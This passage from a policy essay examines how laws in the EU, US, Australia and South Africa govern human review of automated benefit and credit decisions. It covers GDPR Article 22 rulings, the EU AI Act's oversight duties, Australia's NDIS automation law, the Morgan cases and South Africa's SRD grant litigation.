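| Conditions on automating judgment (Australia) | Objective criteria, published in advance | The criteria are objective but legally wrong |
| Court review of who decided (the *Morgan* cases) | The official considers the evidence | Courts presume that she did |

### When is a decision "solely" automated?

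Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Refusing someone a disability benefit would count. But a country can authorise such decisions by statute if it provides suitable safeguards, and this exception matters most to agencies.

Green found three approaches to human oversight in the policies he surveyed, and ranks limits on "solely" automated decisions as the least stringent. An official who approves 500 refusals in an eight-hour day spends less than a minute on each, but the agency can say that a person took part in all of them. European data protection authorities have advised that token involvement isn't enough, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. Washington State similarly requires "meaningful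 human review" when its agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions. Someone still has to prove that a particular review wasn't meaningful, and the agency usually holds the evidence.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 of the GDPR harder to avoid. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily. Otherwise the applicant would have been stuck, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, claimed it hadn't made the decision.

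The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office that buys risk scores from a contractor, but the court didn't specify how much reliance is too much. A low override rate wouldn't settle that question, as VA's figures showed. A court would need to know what officials do when the evidence contradicts the score. If the court only counted overrides, an agency could protect itself by telling staff to change a few results each month, whether or not those results were wrong.

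A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian mobile phone company that had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet Austria assessed the customer's credit automatically. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, but an explanation of how different personal data would have changed the outcome might be. If the company claims the details are trade secrets, it must give them to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

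An explanation like this could help the woman whose disability claim failed in June because the retrained model gave less weight to her doctor's statement. But an agency might truthfully tell her that another kind of scan would have changed the result, without mentioning the doctor's statement. This right to an explanation also depends on Article 22, so if the agency persuades a court that its officials really decide, she has to rely on the ordinary duty to give reasons.

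### What the EU AI Act asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits.

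These duties mostly concern what the overseer is able to do. An agency could show an inspector a training record, a manual that warns about automation bias and a working override button without knowing whether its staff catch errors. The agency could find out by planting errors in a sample of cases, but Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share that overseers must catch.

Some tools also fall outside these duties. The Act's definition of AI isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it would probably have excluded Robodebt's income averaging. A tool that only prepares material for an official's assessment might be exempt too, unless it profiles individuals.

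The oversight duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU agreed this year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions. For high-risk systems that public authorities already have by then, the deadline is August 2030. As of December 2026, no European benefits agency has to comply with Article 14.

### Human review as a way out of the rules

In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets safeguards for "high-impact" AI. A tool is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must assess how such a tool affects privacy and civil rights, train the staff who use it, and let the people affected appeal.

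According to *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026), the Department of Homeland Security has used human review as a reason not to label several of its tools high-impact. The department accepted that the memorandum presumes these tools to be high-impact, but said they weren't because staff did not rely fully on their output. One of them is a surveillance tower that detects people near the border and alerts agents. The department says the tower merely reports the presence of something it was trained to detect.

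Froude, a research analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, replies that agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go. This argument is persuasive about where agents are sent but less so about arrests, because an agent who arrives can see and question the person. The department's reasoning would be more troubling in a benefits office, where the official may see only what the software selected.

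The department's critics can also point to the memorandum's phrase "a principal basis", which need not mean the only basis. A person can make the final decision and still base it mainly on a score. On the department's reading, human review replaces the other safeguards instead of adding to them. Even when an agency does class a tool as high-impact, its chief AI officer can waive the requirements.

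### Reserving the decision for an employee

American merit-staffing rules instead specify who may make decisions. For programmes such as unemployment insurance, states must use civil servants hired on merit and protected from political pressure. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) trace these rules to the programmes' origins. They also find that federal regulations contradict one another, because some require merit staff to make benefit determinations while others require states to outsource technology.

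The conflict became severe during the pandemic, when claims in some states reached 33 times their normal level. One state estimated that it needed at least three times as many staff, but its workforce grew by only 42 percent from 2020 to 2021. A state in that position could have civil servants make every determination and pay people late, or automate and risk breaking the staffing rules.

It might also satisfy both on paper. If a contractor's software finds the facts, applies the rules and drafts the letter, a civil servant can formally determine the claim with one click. It seems unclear how much of this the law allows.

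Chatbots can also easily slide from general guidance, which anyone may give, into advice about a particular claim, which states have traditionally reserved for civil servants. New York City's chatbot wrongly told landlords that they could reject tenants who used federal housing vouchers. If a state's chatbot wrongly told a worker that she didn't qualify for benefits, she might never apply, and no civil servant would review her case.

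Congress set a similar limit for veterans' claims in 2022, but stated it as a principle that automation "should not be end-to-end". The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) still uses software to grant some death-benefit claims without an official's involvement. A widow whose claim is granted has little reason to sue over this, so a court may never consider whether VA exceeded that limit.

Applied strictly, the principle would also stop the automatic payments VA makes to families of veterans rated 100 percent disabled. Those families would wait longer while a clerk confirmed a rating already on file. VA's practice of sending every possible refusal to an employee protects claimants with less delay, and Congress could make that practice binding.

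### Australia lets computers make "evaluative determinations"

In August 2026 Australia gave the agency that runs the National Disability Insurance Scheme broad permission to automate. The scheme pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities, and handles about 660,000 payment claims a day. On 19 August Parliament passed a bill reforming the scheme, and it became law the next day, according to the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Introduction into parliament*. The automation provisions took effect a week later.

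The law allows computers to make "evaluative determinations", which involve exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment or forming a state of mind, but Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes a narrower use. Before automating such a determination, the agency's chief executive must issue a document listing circumstances in which the answer is always the same. Each circumstance must be objective enough for a computer to recognise, and a human decides any case that doesn't fit. For example, software might approve a cheap piece of equipment for someone if it costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved list and is consistent with their plan.

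This is a rule-based system, and a machine-learning score that shifts with each retraining would fit the requirement badly. The chief executive must also publish the proposed document seven days before issuing it, which is short but long enough for an expert to spot a plain mistake. The criteria have to match the law as well as be objective. Robodebt shows the weakness of testing only for objectivity, since a computer can determine objectively that someone's averaged pay exceeds the income she reported.

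The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney wanted tighter limits. In their submission to the Senate inquiry, *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) said they knew of no earlier Australian law that had expressly allowed computers to exercise discretion. They would generally forbid this except where it clearly benefits the person. The University of Technology Sydney (2026) also warned that the bill would let software decide how much support someone needs, and that the law doesn't set out what the required guidance must contain.

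The provisions on the law's initial list mainly cover payments and the sorting of supports into groups. The government left out the new method of setting people's budgets because it had not yet worked out how automation would work there. But the minister can add provisions later without a new act, through an instrument that parliament may disallow.

The law makes the chief executive responsible for everything the software does by treating each automated action as the chief executive's own. The chief executive may replace any result that is not "correct or preferable", a power that the assessors who use Australia's aged-care tool lack. But the chief executive can't delegate any of the powers over automation. If one payment decision in 1,000 were wrong, there would be 660 errors a day, and correcting them at five minutes each would take the chief executive 55 hours. Brennan and colleagues wanted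 ordinary officers to be able to correct results too.

The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the software acts lawfully, but a failure to do so doesn't invalidate its decisions. The Parliament of Australia justifies this by citing the disruption that would follow if thousands of daily payments became legally doubtful. That is a good reason to protect payments people have already received, but a weaker one to protect refusals, which the agency could reconsider without taking money from anyone.

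People keep the same rights to a review or court hearing as they would have against a human decision. Any notice the law already requires must state that a computer made the decision, but leaving this out doesn't invalidate the decision. The agency's annual report must describe the kinds of computer decisions that the chief executive found wrong or replaced. It doesn't have to include the number of these decisions, so readers couldn't calculate an error rate from it.

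Australia still has no general law on automated decisions, though the Attorney-General is developing a framework. iTnews reported that only four of 23 agencies authorised to use automated decision-making disclosed on their websites that they used it. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill on 7 September, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). It does not appear to have become law.

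### The Secretary who dipped into the record

American courts have struggled since the 1930s to determine whether the official named in a decision really made it. In *Morgan v. United States*, firms that sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had set their maximum rates without hearing or reading the evidence. The Supreme Court held in 1936 that whoever decides a case must consider the evidence, though assistants may sift and analyse it first.

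The case returned two years later. The record had more than 10,000 pages of testimony, and the Secretary admitted that he had read only parts of it, relying otherwise on written arguments and discussions with his staff. The Court declined to examine his thinking but set the order aside because the firms had never had a fair chance to answer the government's proposals. Lawyers later questioned the same Secretary at length about how he had reached a later decision, and in 1941 the Court said that he should not have been questioned about it.

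Courts now presume that officials considered what they were supposed to consider, unless a challenger has strong evidence of bad faith. In 2019, for example, the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Secretary's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that it was contrived. But if the warehouse worker with the damaged spine suspects that an examiner approved a drafted refusal without opening her medical records, she probably has no evidence, and the presumption prevents her from questioning the examiner to get it.

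Cuéllar, who proposed relaxing this presumption, also suggested in The Regulatory Review that courts and policymakers consider making specific decision-makers accountable. An agency could meet his demand that officials recognise the risks of their software by having each of them sign a form once a year. It would be more useful to check what an official did. If the software's log shows that she had a file open for only eight seconds, that is enough to show she didn't review it properly, without any inquiry into what she was thinking.

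Logs are imperfect because an official may leave a file open without reading it. Letting every claimant demand them would also be expensive in a system that handles millions of claims. In a single case about the whole system, a court could instead examine the logs for a random sample of refusals, with the claimants' names removed.

### South Africa's ruling on relief grants

A court can also review the standard that software applies, regardless of who formally made the decision. South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in 2020 for people with almost no income. It now pays R370 (about $23) a month. From April 2022 people could apply only online, and the rules often treated automated checks of bank accounts and government databases as final, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). Any deposit could count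 as income, even a loan or money received for someone else. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022.

In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared several of the rules unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. Judge Leonard Twala found that the online application had an "ulterior purpose", because the authorities had stayed within budget by keeping out people who qualified (Daily Maverick, *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people*, 2026). He also redefined income as money someone receives regularly from work, business or investments (Daily Maverick, *High court declares SRD grant regulations unconstitutional*, 2025).

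The ruling doesn't make automation unlawful in itself. A human reviewer who had to count every deposit as income would also have done little for these applicants. The new definition would help them whether a person or a computer applied it.

The groups that brought the case told the appeal court that the databases were wrong 33 percent of the time and that 99 percent of appeals failed, according to allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026). If the first figure means that 33 percent of refusals were wrong, and people who appealed were typical of those refused, 1,000 appeals would include about 330 wrong refusals. With 99 percent of appeals failing, at most ten of those refusals would be corrected.

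Relief through the courts has been slow. The groups began the case in July 2023, and the government appealed after losing. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled by late November, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. In South Africa, an appeal normally suspends a court's order, so people may still face the same checks. Someone wrongly refused since the case began would have lost about R15,000.

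The government told the appeal judges that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). The High Court's order to raise the grant and its income limit over time is separate from its ruling on the automated checks, so the appeal judges could reject that order and still uphold the ruling.

### Approval before adoption

Green would put the main safeguard before an agency starts using an algorithm. He calls this institutional oversight, as distinct from oversight by the official handling the case. The agency would first have to justify in writing why a high-stakes decision should involve an algorithm. If the algorithm violated fundamental rights, suited the task badly or was untrustworthy, the agency could not use it, however many people reviewed its results. The agency would also have to show that the planned human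 oversight works and that the algorithm improves officials' decisions. It would then publish the justification, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it.

This would have exposed some of the failures described earlier. Michigan would have had to explain how an unanswered questionnaire proves fraud, and Arkansas would have had to explain how its form dealt with an amputee. But an agency can produce a misleading justification. VA's quality staff, for example, reported that its blood-pressure sheets were 100 percent accurate, which would have looked excellent in a public report. Someone outside the project therefore needs to test the tool, and enough people with relevant knowledge need to read the results.

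A more basic objection is that claimants keep suffering from the old process while the agency waits for approval. Ho and colleagues argue that rigid legal limits have helped keep agencies on 1970s technology. For much of 2020, more than a third of applicants for unemployment insurance waited over a month for benefits. Green's procedure requires the agency to justify the new tool but not the delays and errors of the existing process.

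Whether a review is worth the delay depends on how long it takes. Suppose five agencies each want to adopt a tool. Four of the tools would each prevent 2,000 wrong decisions a year, while the fifth has a fault that would cause 20,000 before anyone stopped it. A one-year review that catches the faulty tool avoids those 20,000 wrong decisions, but the delay allows 8,000 that the other four tools would have prevented. If the review takes three years, the delay allows 24,000, and claimants would have been better off without the review. The break-even point is two and a half years, or 15 months if the review catches a faulty tool only half the time.

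Ho and colleagues propose making evaluation a requirement of due process. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, courts weigh the risk that a procedure will wrongly deprive someone of a benefit. An agency can't know whether software raises or lowers that risk unless it evaluates both the software and its staff. Ho and colleagues therefore argue that adopting AI without evaluation is probably unconstitutional. They cite the Internal Revenue Service, which evaluated its telephone help lines as it added automated assistance, as evidence that a large agency with limited money can do such evaluations.

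The main difference between their proposal and Green's is that theirs requires evidence but does not require public approval for every tool. An evaluation on a few hundred files would probably be enough for a program that sorts scanned records. Green's extra step makes more sense for a system that can cut off someone's income, because the public may reasonably object to such a system even if it makes fewer mistakes than officials do.
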